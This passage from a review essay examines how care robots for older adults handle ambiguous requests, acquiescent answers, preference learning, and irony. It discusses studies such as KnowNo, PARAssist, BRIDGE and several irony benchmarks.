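The threshold is only useful if the robot has a reasonable estimate of p, and language models can be very confident and wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a method called KnowNo that works even when the model's confidence is inaccurate. In their example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot proceeds as follows:

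1. A language model lists up to four possible actions, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If there are more, it asks the person to choose among them.

KnowNo sets the cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. The researchers collect N example situations and label the right action in each. Each situation's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that probability was low. The researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose an acceptable failure rate, ε. They round (N + 1) × (1 − ε) up to a whole number, and q is the score at that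 position in the list. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 400 examples and an acceptable failure rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. If q is 0.7, the robot keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks. The method guarantees that the robot will keep the right option at least 85% of the time, as long as new situations come from the same mix as the examples. Ren and colleagues also tighten the cut-off slightly to allow for an unlucky set of examples.

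A poor model therefore leads to more questions instead of more mistakes. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in a set of kitchen tasks, the plans still met the 85% target, but the share of tasks that needed help rose from 67% to 86%. With PaLM 2, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% without any help. Across all the experiments, KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than simpler methods.

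The researchers made these tasks ambiguous on purpose. Even so, a robot that asked about two of every three requests would wear most people out. KnowNo is designed to keep the list of options short, but it doesn't account for how tired the person is. It also allows the same failure rate for every task unless someone sets a lower one for medicine than for blankets.

The guarantee is also an average. Suppose that a woman makes nine in ten of a household's requests, and her husband, whose requests have gaps that are harder to fill, makes the rest. The robot could meet its 85% target overall while getting most of his requests wrong. To avoid this, it would need separate examples from him. Ren and colleagues expect that a robot could gather examples by working with its user at home, but at ten requests a day, collecting 400 would take 40 days. Examples from young adults in a laboratory would be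 quicker to collect, but the guarantee would no longer hold for him.

The guarantee also depends on the person answering faithfully whenever the robot asks. Ren and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave human error to later work. If an older man picked the last option he heard because he had forgotten the others, the guarantee would no longer hold, and the robot would not detect the problem.

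### Reading too much into what people leave out

A builder that follows context with Lisa misjudges her, because it assumes that she omits only what it can recover. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied a more general form of this mistake. They compared a robot that assumes people are "literal", meaning they simply pursue their goals, with one that assumes people are "pedagogic", meaning they choose their actions to teach the robot something. Neither label refers to the literal meaning of words, because the robots learn by watching people.

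For example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a woman walk to her door along the pavement. If she was showing the robot what is allowed, she would have crossed the grass if that were permitted, so the robot should conclude that the grass is forbidden. If she was only going home, she might have taken either route, and the robot has learned very little. A robot that wrongly assumes she was teaching will be far too sure that the grass is forbidden.

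Milli and Dragan proved that this is the worse mistake to make. Write H₀ for the literal person, H₁ for the pedagogic one, R₀ for the robot that assumes a literal person and R₁ for the robot that assumes a pedagogic one. U is how well they do together. Then:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality takes one step to prove. R₁ is by definition the best partner for H₁, so it does at least as well with her as R₀ does. H₁ adapts her behaviour to help R₀, so she does at least as well with it as H₀ does. R₀ is the best partner for H₀, so it does at least as well with her as R₁ does. Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching therefore ranks last, so it can never do better than wrongly assuming that she isn't.

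They then tested the two robots on records of 60 people moving through a grid whose coloured tiles could be safe or dangerous. Some people were only collecting points, while others knew that a learner would study their route. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did badly when people were not teaching. More surprisingly, it did no better than the other robot when people were teaching, as the difference was small enough to be chance.

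This may be partly because people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When the researchers simulated a similar mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. Inconsistent teaching doesn't explain the whole result, and giving the robot a more accurate model of how people behave did not fix the problem.

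This does not justify the robot waiter that answered "Can I have one water?" by confirming that it was allowed. R₀ still infers what the person wants from what she does, but it does not treat everything she doesn't do as a message. This could matter a good deal in care. If a woman tells a robot about her sore knee and doesn't mention her chest, a robot that expects her to be fully informative may conclude that her chest is fine, when she may not have thought of it or not have wanted to make a fuss.

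The experiment used routes on a grid rather than speech, and people have had far more practice at being informative in words. The Rational Speech Acts model predicts people's behaviour well in simple games. But Goodman and Frank distinguish assuming that speakers are rational from asking how rational they are, since real speakers are often hurried or absorbed in their own point of view.

### When a word won't come

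Some older people leave words out because they can't find them. A man with word-finding trouble may ask for "the thing" when he means his reading lamp, or say "bring me my..." and stop. His gaps differ from Pia's because he did not judge that the robot could fill them, and they may not match Lisa's rate of one in three either.

People appear to make allowances for a speaker's language problems. Listeners who hear "the big" usually look at once towards a big glass that stands near a smaller one, since the speaker would otherwise have no reason to mention size. Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) report that listeners seem to adjust this inference to how competent the speaker is with language. Grodner and Sedivy (2011), in *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, studied this by telling listeners that the speaker had an impairment that caused language problems.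 A care robot that made the same adjustment would conclude nothing from the man saying "cup" and not "blue cup", since he may have meant the blue one and lost the word.

His complete requests deserve as much trust as anyone's. Both the models and the human participants recognised that Lisa's did. If he says "Please close the window", the robot should close it. His struggle for a word an hour ago is no reason to ask whether he is sure.

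When there is a gap, the results favour asking, but the kind of question matters more than it did with Lisa. She always supplied the missing colour. This man may be as stuck for the word as Alina was for "heating pad". Suppose he asks for "the thing", and three objects on the table are equally likely. Using the blanket's values, with a gain of 3, a loss of 1 and a cost of 1 per question:

| What the robot does | Chance of bringing the right object | Expected value |
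|---|---|---|
| Brings one of the three | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Asks "What thing?" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Points to each in turn and waits for a nod | 0.95 | 1.80 |

The chances in this table are invented too, but they show how an open question can be worse than a guess, and an easier question much better than either. If pointing tired him twice as much, its value would be 0.8, and it would still be the best choice.

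A robot in a shared home also has to know who is speaking. If the man's wife leaves out only what is obvious, the robot can fill in what she omits and ask her husband about what he omits. In the confidence experiment, Gemini stayed distrustful when Pia took over from Lisa, which people rarely did. A robot that did the same would start questioning the wife because of her husband's difficulties.

The robot shouldn't settle on a fixed view of the husband either. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, notes that tiredness and inattention can affect how well anyone conveys or understands implied meaning. The speakers in these experiments behaved the same way throughout, and the researchers did not study older people with word-finding trouble. He may speak fluently at breakfast but struggle to find nouns by evening. If the robot relies on an average of the whole day, it will ask him too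 many questions in the morning and too few at night.

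## A home robot that learns which help its user wants

When the man with word-finding trouble asks for "the thing", a robot can learn little from his words, but it may learn more from what he has done all week. If he fetches his own newspaper and asks for help only with things on high shelves, he probably means something on a high shelf. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, describe a robot that makes this kind of guess. They wanted it to learn what users like without demonstrations, which can be difficult for older people with limited mobility.

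### How the robot arrives at a guess

In the home version, the system goes through these steps:

1. Every 2.5 seconds, a small vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) notes where the user is and what she is doing. Every 25 seconds, it uses the last minute of notes to name her activity, such as cooking.
2. After an activity, a larger model, GPT-5.4, rates five pictures of it for 15 physical and mental demands. These include lifting, reaching overhead, bending down, eyesight, memory and the risk of slipping. Each rating is low, medium or high.
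3. When she asks the robot to do something, GPT-5.4 rates that task too, as if she were doing it herself.
4. Before each new request, the software trains a classifier on the past seven days of ratings. The classifier learns how the tasks she hands over differ from those she does alone.
5. If the new request is vague, GPT-5.4 lists ten things the robot could do. It takes account of the room, her last five minutes, her week's activities and her last five requests. It gives each candidate a relevance score and words it as a question, such as "Do you want me to bring you a cup?"
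6. The classifier gives each candidate a preference score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely she is to want help with a task that makes those demands. The robot multiplies the two scores and offers her the one or two candidates with the highest products.
7. The robot carries out the task she chooses and adds it to the record of things she wanted help with.

The classifier is a logistic regression, which calculates the preference score as

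1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₅x₁₅))

Here x₁ to x₁₅ are the ratings, with 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high. The software learns the values of b from the user's history.

Suppose a woman with a bad back asks for help with things on the floor and does everything else herself. To keep the sum short, let only bending matter, with b₀ at −1.4 and a weight of 1.8 for bending. The preference score is then 0.20 for a task with little bending, 0.60 for a medium amount and 0.90 for a lot. She stands at the washing machine and says, "Help me with the laundry." With invented relevance scores, three of the candidates might look like this:

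| Candidate | Relevance | Bending | Preference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the detergent from a low stool | 0.8 | Medium | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Take a shirt off the top of the dryer | 0.7 | Low | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Pick up a sock from the floor | 0.6 | High | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The detergent is the most relevant, but the sock ranks narrowly first because of her history, so the robot asks whether she wants it to pick up the sock. The product of 0.54 only ranks the sock above the others. It isn't the probability that she meant the sock, so a designer couldn't compare it directly with a threshold for asking. PARAssist doesn't need a threshold because it always asks.

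### The laundry trials

Aliasghari and Nejat tested the system on three sets of home videos. In the first four videos of each set, the user did ordinary activities and made a total of eight clear requests. The user asked for help with reaching high in the first set, bending down in the second and heavy lifting in the third. In the fifth video of every set, the user opened a washing machine, pressed some buttons and said "help me with the laundry".

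The researchers ran each set ten times with more model reasoning and ten times with less. They counted how often at least one of the top two suggestions both helped start the wash and involved the kind of effort this user usually handed over.

| Help the user usually asked for | Successes, more reasoning | Average wait | Successes, less reasoning | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching high | 9 of 10 | 76 seconds | 8 of 10 | 24 seconds |
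| Bending down | 10 of 10 | 56 seconds | 10 of 10 | 22 seconds |
| Heavy lifting | 10 of 10 | 62 seconds | 7 of 10 | 20 seconds |

After a minute of silence, many people would assume the robot hadn't heard them, or would have picked up the sock themselves.

The researchers then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the preference score, neither of the top two suggestions involved the usual kind of effort in 7 of 10 reaching runs and 6 of 10 lifting runs. The perfect score for bending is weaker evidence of learning, because the sock on the floor was conspicuous and the system often suggested bending tasks anyway. Without the relevance score, the first suggestion in 4 of 10 reaching runs involved reaching but did nothing to start the wash. The same happened in 4 runs without the user's history in the model's instructions. So a robot that relied on preference alone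 would sometimes offer a familiar kind of help at the wrong moment.

Aliasghari and Nejat also put the system on a physical robot at a university reception desk. A member of the research team played the receptionist, and colleagues played students and an instructor. In one scenario, the receptionist asked for help only with tasks that required a long walk, and in the other, only with tasks that required remembering the class schedule. At the end of both scenarios, two classrooms needed for an exam were occupied, and the receptionist asked the robot to make an announcement without saying where. The robot went to the distant classroom in the first scenario and announced a schedule change in a different classroom in the second.

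The same request therefore led to different help, depending on the speaker's history. But the researchers had built a pattern into that history, and they judged the suggestions by whether they fitted it. They did not compare the suggestions with what a user had privately wanted, leaving that to future user studies. They report no trials with older adults.

### Offering a guess

PARAssist's offers, like Dora's guesses about the heating pad, need only a yes or a no, whereas an open question requires the user to put an answer into words. *Interviewing elderly in nursing homes* (2018) analyses two surveys about pain and supports the yes-or-no format. Residents gave fewer non-answers when a question had only two possible answers, and more when the question was long.

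A robot that acts without asking spares the user a question, but gives them no chance to refuse unwanted help before it starts. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning*, built a robot arm that watches someone lay out number blocks and adds the next block unasked. After "2 + 3 =", for example, it should add the 5. It made the right decision in all 20 scenes where the right block was available. In another 20 scenes no block was right, and the arm should have waited and reported that there was no solution, but in 8 of them it didn't. Typically, its model inferred that the person might want the table tidied and proposed moving blocks they had just put down.

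However, this only works if people reject wrong guesses. Suppose the robot's guess has a 0.6 chance of being right, and a woman says yes to 95% of right guesses. If she also says yes to 5% of wrong ones, her yes raises the chance that the guess is right to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.02), or about 0.97. If she is agreeable and says yes to 30% of wrong guesses, her yes raises it only to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.12), or about 0.83. Her no lowers it to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.28), or about 0.10, so the robot has more reason to doubt her yes than her no.

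### When yes is the easy answer

Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for the habit of agreeing regardless of the question. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European survey data, cites evidence that it is more common among older people and people with less education. *Can you tell people’s cognitive ability level from their response patterns* cites other research linking it to lower cognitive ability. These findings may overstate the problem for simple offers, because accepting a cup of tea is different from agreeing with an abstract statement on a survey.

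In *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, Biondi, Mazza and colleagues (2020) used a method closer to a conversation. They read a short story to 172 Italians without signs of dementia and, 50 minutes later, asked them 20 questions about it, 15 of which were misleading. The interviewer then told participants that they had done badly and asked all the questions again.

| Age group | Misleading questions they gave in to (of 15) | Answers they changed after criticism (of 20) |
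|---|---|---|
| 55–64 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| 65–74 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| 75 and over | 8.6 | 7.2 |

The oldest group also remembered less of the story, and people with poorer memories gave in more often. This is more worrying for questions about the past, such as "Did you ask me to throw this away?", than for questions about present wants, because a woman who can't remember a story may still know whether she wants a drink. The results also suggest that a robot shouldn't keep asking "Are you sure?", since an older person may take the repetition as criticism and change a correct answer. Biondi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people aged 64 to 74 changed more answers than young adults when the interviewer was abrupt, but not when the interviewer was friendly.

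Dementia can make a yes less reliable in other ways. Matsushita, Yatabe and colleagues (2018), in *Are saving appearance responses typical communication patterns in Alzheimer's disease?*, describe people who keep up appearances by pretending to know an answer. If a robot asks a man who does this, "The blue cup, as usual?", he may say yes because he doesn't want to admit he has forgotten which cup he uses.

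Some people say yes when they mean no. Mulroy, Core and colleagues (2023), in *Binary reversals*, asked the carers of 83 patients about this. Carers reported it in all 21 patients with one form of primary progressive aphasia, a group of dementias that mainly affect language, and in 12 of 27 with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia. Some patients also confused nodding with shaking their heads, or thumbs up with thumbs down. The study recorded only whether this happened, not how often, and patients often corrected themselves. Still, a robot that points at objects and waits for a nod could get the wrong answer from these patients. If it knew the diagnosis, it could pause after the answer and watch for a correction.

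The robot's apparent authority may add to the pressure. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants tended to trust a family health robot over human memory, and many followed its advice even when they suspected a fault. This happened regardless of how much the robot explained. PARAssist can give a reason for its offer, such as having just seen the user in the laundry room. The reason helps her understand the guess but may also make a wrong guess harder to reject.

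*How do persons with dementia participate in decision making related to health* describes helpers who checked that people had understood, reminded them of their options and gave them time to answer. A robot could similarly ask, "Would you like tea, water or nothing?", and show the cup before pouring. This question is harder to answer than a yes-or-no question, so it may work better for people who tend to agree than for people who struggle for words.

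Acquiescence also affects what PARAssist learns. When a user accepts an offer, the system records the task as one she wanted help with. If she says yes only to be agreeable, the system becomes more likely to make similar offers.

### An arm that confirms or asks

Besides making offers, a robot can guard against wrong guesses by making its actions easy to correct while they are under way. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, a system for a robot arm that scratches, feeds or washes someone. The Carnegie Mellon team's earlier robot only announced its planned motions, according to Lindahl (2026), writing for the university. BRIDGE also lets the person change them by speaking.

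The arm pauses while GPT-4.1 interprets the remark. The model receives the last exchange and the planned movement, labelled with nearby body parts. It can change the arm's position, speed or pressure. "Slower" halves the speed, "slightly slower" changes it less, and no single change exceeds a factor of about three. If the person has just said "Go faster", the model interprets "A little bit more" as a request for another, smaller increase.

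A change near one part of the body fades with distance. If the person asks for k times the pressure at the wrist, the multiplier at distance d from it is

1 + (k − 1) × e^(−d²/2σ²), where σ = 7 cm

Doubling the pressure means setting k to 2. The arm then presses twice as hard at the wrist, about 1.6 times as hard 7 cm away and about 1.1 times as hard 14 cm away.

The robot then states the change, for example "I'm decreasing the pressure by half", and carries on. If someone says "This doesn't feel good", the robot changes nothing and asks an open question. Wang and colleagues instructed the model not to suggest speed, position or pressure unless the person had mentioned it, so that users would keep control. This also avoids acquiescence, because a question like "What feels wrong?" can't be answered with a yes. But the person has to put the problem into words, which PARAssist's offers are meant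 to avoid.

Wang and colleagues tested BRIDGE with 18 residents of an independent living community, aged 74 to 90. Each resident guided a scratching tool to a mark on the forearm and adjusted the speed of a spoon of applesauce and the pressure of a dry washcloth. The residents did each task with three versions of the robot: BRIDGE, a version that made changes silently and ignored unclear remarks, and a version that paused when they spoke but never changed anything.

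Residents could move the tool to the mark and speed up the spoon with both responsive versions. They rated the two about equally for control and success, but found BRIDGE more interactive, were more confident it had understood them and could tell more easily what had changed. All 18 preferred BRIDGE. They welcomed its questions, which it asked after 17% of remarks, but were less united about its confirmations, which one person thought would become annoying over time. The average delay was 1.7 seconds, far shorter than PARAssist's, although interpreting "slower" is a much simpler task than listing ten ways to help with laundry.

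In the washing task, most residents thought they had succeeded even with the robot that never changed its pressure. They did not make this mistake in the scratching task, where they could see whether the tool had reached the mark. BRIDGE's language model writes the confirmation before the arm makes the change. If the arm then failed to press more gently, a resident might still believe the confirmation, so the robot should check the pressure with a sensor.

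BRIDGE's instructions can also lead the robot to take users too literally. They list "I'm sore" as a remark to ignore, alongside "I'm happy today". Someone who says "I'm sore" while a cloth is rubbing her arm may well want less pressure, and the robot should at least ask. Under the instructions, the robot stops completely only when a user explicitly says "stop", so "That's enough, thank you" might not end the wash.

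### What a better guess costs

BRIDGE remembers only the last exchange, so a resident who wanted gentle pressure yesterday may have to ask for it again today. PARAssist's longer memory could spare her that. Better guesses also reduce the harm done by acquiescence. If the robot's guess has a 0.9 chance of being right instead of 0.6, the agreeable woman's yes raises that chance to about 0.97, which is as reliable as the other woman's yes was when the chance started at 0.6.

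PARAssist has to watch the user to improve its guesses. It takes a picture every 2.5 seconds, or 1,440 an hour, and stores the pictures with its notes. The small model runs on the researchers' own computer, but the system also sends selected pictures to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The reception version also transcribes the user's conversations with other people. In a home, these could include a call to the doctor or a conversation with a visiting daughter, who may never have agreed to be transcribed. Aliasghari and Nejat discuss only technical limitations, such as the robot missing a quick action between pictures and then offering help with something the user has already done.

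Older people don't necessarily object to monitoring more than younger people do. In *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?*, they were about as willing as younger people to have a robot monitor their diet, but less willing to have it remind them to eat and drink. However, agreeing to have meals monitored is much narrower than agreeing to a camera that follows every activity.

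The history can also go out of date. If a woman breaks her wrist, the past week's records still show her lifting her own saucepans, so PARAssist may rank help with them too low when she needs it. After a bout of flu, the robot may keep offering help she no longer wants. These mistakes fade because the history covers only seven days, but that limit also leaves few examples to learn from. Someone who asks for help twice a day provides 14 requests for a classifier that weighs 15 demands. The preference score also doesn't account for the time of day.

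Even when nothing changes, the record doesn't show why a user does a task herself or hands it over. A woman may carry her own laundry because she enjoys it, because her physiotherapist told her to or because she doesn't like to ask for help, and PARAssist counts all three as a preference for doing it alone. It also can't distinguish a task she can no longer do from one she handed over because she was in a hurry. If the robot then takes over the task, the record gains no new examples of her doing it herself and looks more and more like that of someone who wants help.

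In *The development and preliminary psychometric properties of two positive psychology outcome measures*, participants said that too much support could frustrate a person with dementia, while too little could make them feel neglected. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a medication-management robot that adapts the amount of help to what the person needs, an approach borrowed from occupational therapy. A laundry robot could do the same by picking up the sock and leaving the washing machine to her. In the trials, PARAssist mostly suggested doing small parts of the job like this, which is a strength.

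Users could also supply some of this information themselves. The woman with the bad back could tell the robot once that she can't bend but likes to do the rest of the laundry, so the robot wouldn't need a week of pictures to learn this. Some people would find this embarrassing, and others would forget to update the robot or not notice that they had begun to struggle. The robot might still need to watch for changes, but it could watch less and ask her before treating a change as a new preference. People also differ in how they want a robot to raise such changes. One participant in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) said that the robot should know whether a person "likes being told or asked".

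## Irony and teasing

A care robot that learns a user's preferences from her remarks can get them wrong when she is joking. For example, if the robot brings an older woman boiled fish for the third time in a week and she says, "Lovely, boiled fish again," it may record that she likes boiled fish.

An older woman might complain about boiled fish by praising it ironically. If the robot takes her literally, it records boiled fish as a favourite and asks the kitchen for more. She then gets more fish, and her next joke about it seems to confirm the record. If the robot recognises the irony but infers too much from it, it reports that she is refusing food. A nurse may come to ask about her appetite, even though she was going to eat the fish anyway.

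The robot would do well to leave the plate and say, "That's the third time this week. Shall I ask what else they have for tomorrow?" If the robot is wrong about the irony and the woman really does like boiled fish, she can just say no. Asking "Were you being sarcastic?" would spoil the joke and make her either complain formally or deny that she had complained. A robot can leave most ironic remarks unresolved like this, but it needs to find out what a person means by a joke about dying.

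She is probably not very upset. In *Sarcasm and emoticons*, Filik, Țurcan and colleagues (2015) found that people rated written sarcastic criticism as less negative than literal criticism. Irony lets her grumble without complaining directly. The robot can check her plate to see whether she is eating, and if she leaves most of her food at several meals, it should tell the staff, whatever she said about the fish.

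Teasing often uses rude words to convey a friendly meaning. A man who says "Mind my toes, you great lump" to a robot may be fond of it, but he still wants it to mind his toes. The robot might mistake the insult for a real complaint about its size, or dismiss the whole remark as banter and run over his foot.

### What gives irony away

Cui (2022), in *Respecting the Old and Loving the Young*, describes a theory in which listeners weigh several cues to irony at once, along with the words. A robot that works from a transcript loses some of these cues.

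| Cue | Example | What a transcript keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Again" | All of it |
| Mismatch with known facts | She left most of the fish on Monday | Nothing, unless someone mentions Monday |
| Tone of voice | A slow, flat "lovely" | Nothing |
| Facial expression | A raised eyebrow | Nothing |
| Shared history | She calls every dull meal "lovely" | Only earlier remarks that the robot has stored |

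The robot can make up for some of this by keeping a record of meals and earlier conversations, but it can't recover her tone from the word "lovely".

Shared history includes how the speaker and listener feel about each other. Cui cites research in which people were more likely to understand an insult as an ironic compliment if the speaker and listener liked each other, and a compliment as an ironic insult if they didn't. A robot may not know whether its user likes it, so it has no obvious equivalent of this cue.

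Sarcasm is easier to recognise when the comment is familiar. Țurcan and Filik (2016), in *An Eye-Tracking Investigation of Written Sarcasm Comprehension*, found that unfamiliar sarcastic comments slowed readers early on, while familiar ones did not. A helper who has heard an older adult call every dull meal "lovely" for months will probably understand the remark at once, and a robot could store the same pattern.

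A person's past use of irony can mislead a care robot if their sense of humour changes. For example, a woman who always said "lovely" as a joke may start to mean it. In *Altered Sense of Humor in Dementia* (Clark, Nicholas and colleagues, 2015), people who knew dementia patients well answered a questionnaire about them. They reported changed responses to humour in around 40% of the 16 patients with Alzheimer's disease, and in all 22 with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia or semantic dementia.

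### How often older people are ironic

There is little evidence on this, and the two findings that Cui reports seem at first to conflict. Younger adults say they use sarcasm more than older adults do. Yet affectionate sarcasm was the commonest kind of humour between older people with mild cognitive impairment and their carers. (Mild cognitive impairment means problems with memory or thinking that are greater than expected for someone's age but milder than dementia.)

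Researchers measured the age difference in sarcasm with a self-report scale, in a study that also tracked younger and older adults' eye movements as they read ironic messages with winking emoticons. The scale shows how sarcastic people think they are, and some older people may not count a dry remark about lunch as sarcasm.

The finding about affectionate sarcasm comes from a study of joking between people with mild cognitive impairment and their carers. They joked to relieve tension and keep things friendly. Everyone in the study, including the carers, was at least 60, so it can't show whether they were more or less sarcastic than younger people.

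Both findings can be true, because a woman may joke less than her granddaughter does and still be sarcastic most of the times she jokes. The people in the study of carers also already knew each other. Cui mentions that the person receiving care may be sarcastic because they have the lower status and can use a joke to regain equal standing.

Neither study involved robots, so someone who depends on a robot for lunch might joke with it for the same reason, or might see no point in joking with a machine. A designer who relied only on the self-report finding might decide that irony hardly matters for older users and build a robot that is badly prepared for people with mild cognitive impairment, who are among those most likely to need it.

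### Irony in writing

The best language models now recognise written irony at least as well as people do. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on eight kinds of language use, including irony, in English and Mandarin Chinese. In one of the test stories, John finishes a race far ahead of everyone else, and his friend laughs and says, "You are so slow!" The model has to choose what the friend meant from four options: John is an outstanding runner, he is a poor one, he needs new running shoes, or he needs a new computer.

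Other items come from television comedies, with the characters' names changed. In an English one, a man with a stiff neck says he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing him with oil. Each language had 25 written irony items and 20 from dialogue, and guessing would get about a quarter of them right. These are the English results:

| | Written stories | Comedy dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97% | 95% |
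| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% | 50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 40% |
| Ten native speakers | not tested | 85% |

In Chinese, Gemini scored 96% on the stories and 95% on the dialogue, compared with 90% for native speakers on the dialogue. Cao and colleagues had switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, and stronger models exist, so a robot with a good connection could probably do even better.

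The small models matter because some robots will have to run them on their own computers, either to keep working when the network fails or to keep private conversations in the home. The number at the end of most of these names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got about half the stories and about a third of the dialogue right. Cao and colleagues also tested four other models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, which scored between 22% and 32% on the English dialogue, about what guessing would achieve. A robot that switches to a small model when its connection drops could miss a joke it would otherwise have understood.

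Most of the models' errors were literal readings. In both languages, these made up more than 84% of their errors on the irony stories. On the comedy dialogue, the share was 54% in English and 76% in Chinese, compared with 45% and 15% for people. The 15% is uncertain because the Chinese speakers made only about 20 errors, three of which were literal.

Prompting the models to consider what the speaker really thought or wanted reduced the share of their errors that came from taking the speaker literally. It also raised their average accuracy on dialogue that tested humour, irony and other implied meanings, from 50% to 53% in English and from 48% to 54% in Chinese. But on the written stories, more of the remaining errors were wrong guesses about a hidden meaning. With a prompt like this, a robot that would have ordered more fish might instead wrongly report a loss of appetite.

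In *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar literal bias in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They gave five models multiple-choice questions about several kinds of implied meaning, with literal readings among the wrong answers. When the models answered wrongly, they chose the literal reading 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

In one Punjabi example, someone arrives late and their aunt says, "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program." All five models interpreted this as a warm welcome. In a Malayalam example, a frustrated father exclaims that he can't even breathe in this house, and the models interpreted this as trouble breathing. A care robot that made this mistake might call an ambulance, so taking words too literally can cause as much alarm as reading too much into them.

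All five models also mistook a sincere remark for mockery when a Punjabi elder told a younger relative that they looked thin, which is a conventional way of showing concern. Making a robot more sensitive to sarcasm therefore won't, by itself, prevent misunderstandings when it serves families from different cultures.

### What a voice adds

A robot could use a model that processes speech directly instead of relying on a transcript. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested eight such models on questions read by synthetic voices. Both the words and the voice could be neutral or frustrated. Frustration differs from irony, but the fish remark poses a similar problem because the displeasure is in the voice, not in the word "lovely".

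When the words were neutral, none of the models labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated. Ten people judged short excerpts correctly 65.3% of the time, while the models did no better than chance on the same excerpts. Seven of the eight models could recognise strong emotion, identifying acted anger in at least 73% of clips, but the models missed milder frustration, which is probably more common in everyday situations such as lunch.

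The two models that Luo and colleagues could examine internally picked up some information about the frustrated voice but lost some of it before answering. A simple classifier applied to the early audio processing identified the frustrated version of a question 67% of the time in one model and 69% in the other. At the point where the models answered, accuracy had fallen to 61% and 54%, compared with 50% for chance.

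Even a robot that matched the human listeners would need other evidence. The listeners labelled 56% of the frustrated excerpts and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated. Suppose a robot is equally good at this and has no idea whether the woman likes boiled fish, so it starts with a probability of 0.5 that she is displeased. Suppose too that she is equally likely to say "lovely" either way. If the robot detects frustration, the probability becomes:

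0.56 / (0.56 + 0.25) ≈ 0.69

If it detects none, the probability falls to 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.75), or about 0.37. If the robot's record of what she has left on her plate already puts the probability that she dislikes the fish at 0.8, detecting frustration raises it to 0.90, and detecting none lowers it only to 0.70. In this example, the record of her meals is better evidence than her tone.

Using tone to detect sarcasm can also cause errors. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two models on clips from English-language sitcoms and Chinese stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic. When they gave the newer model, Qwen3-Omni, the audio as well as the English transcript, it missed fewer sarcastic remarks (down by 7.5% of all clips) but mistook more sincere ones for sarcasm (up by 9.8%). *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm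 Detection* (2025) also reports that adding audio can reduce missed sarcasm but increase false alarms.

The trade-off from adding audio looks much worse in ordinary conversation, where most remarks are sincere. Cui cites an estimate that irony makes up about 8% of conversation between friends. If audio had the same effects there, in 1,000 remarks the robot would recognise about 12 more of the 80 ironic ones but mistake about 180 more of the 920 sincere ones for sarcasm.

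In the English clips, sarcastic speech was typically lower in pitch and longer than sincere speech, with louder peaks. In the Chinese clips, it was longer, with more pausing and more rises and falls in pitch. But the models tended to mistake sincere speech for sarcasm when the pitch was high and the pauses were irregular. Chen and colleagues then took sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. The models judged between 34% and 61% of the altered English clips to be sarcastic, depending on the model and the type of audio. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made the same kind of mistake less often, on at most 17% of clips.

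This could be a particular problem for older people who pause because they are tired, short of breath or looking for a word. If a man with word-finding trouble says "This is... lovely", the pause may make a model more likely to take his thanks as a complaint, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Models should be able to make better use of the voice, since people can. *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) compared people and models on 214 statements from German satirical television. When given only one source of information, people did best with the sound, while models did best with the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the sound and transcript together than with the transcript alone. Adding up to 15 seconds of what came before made the models worse, so giving a robot more of the conversation won't necessarily help it use shared history.

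*ProSarc* (2026) describes a system that looks for sarcasm in sound alone by comparing moment-to-moment changes in the voice with the emotional tone of the whole utterance. A home robot could also compare the woman's "lovely" with how she usually sounds, to avoid mistaking a naturally slow or high voice for sarcasm.

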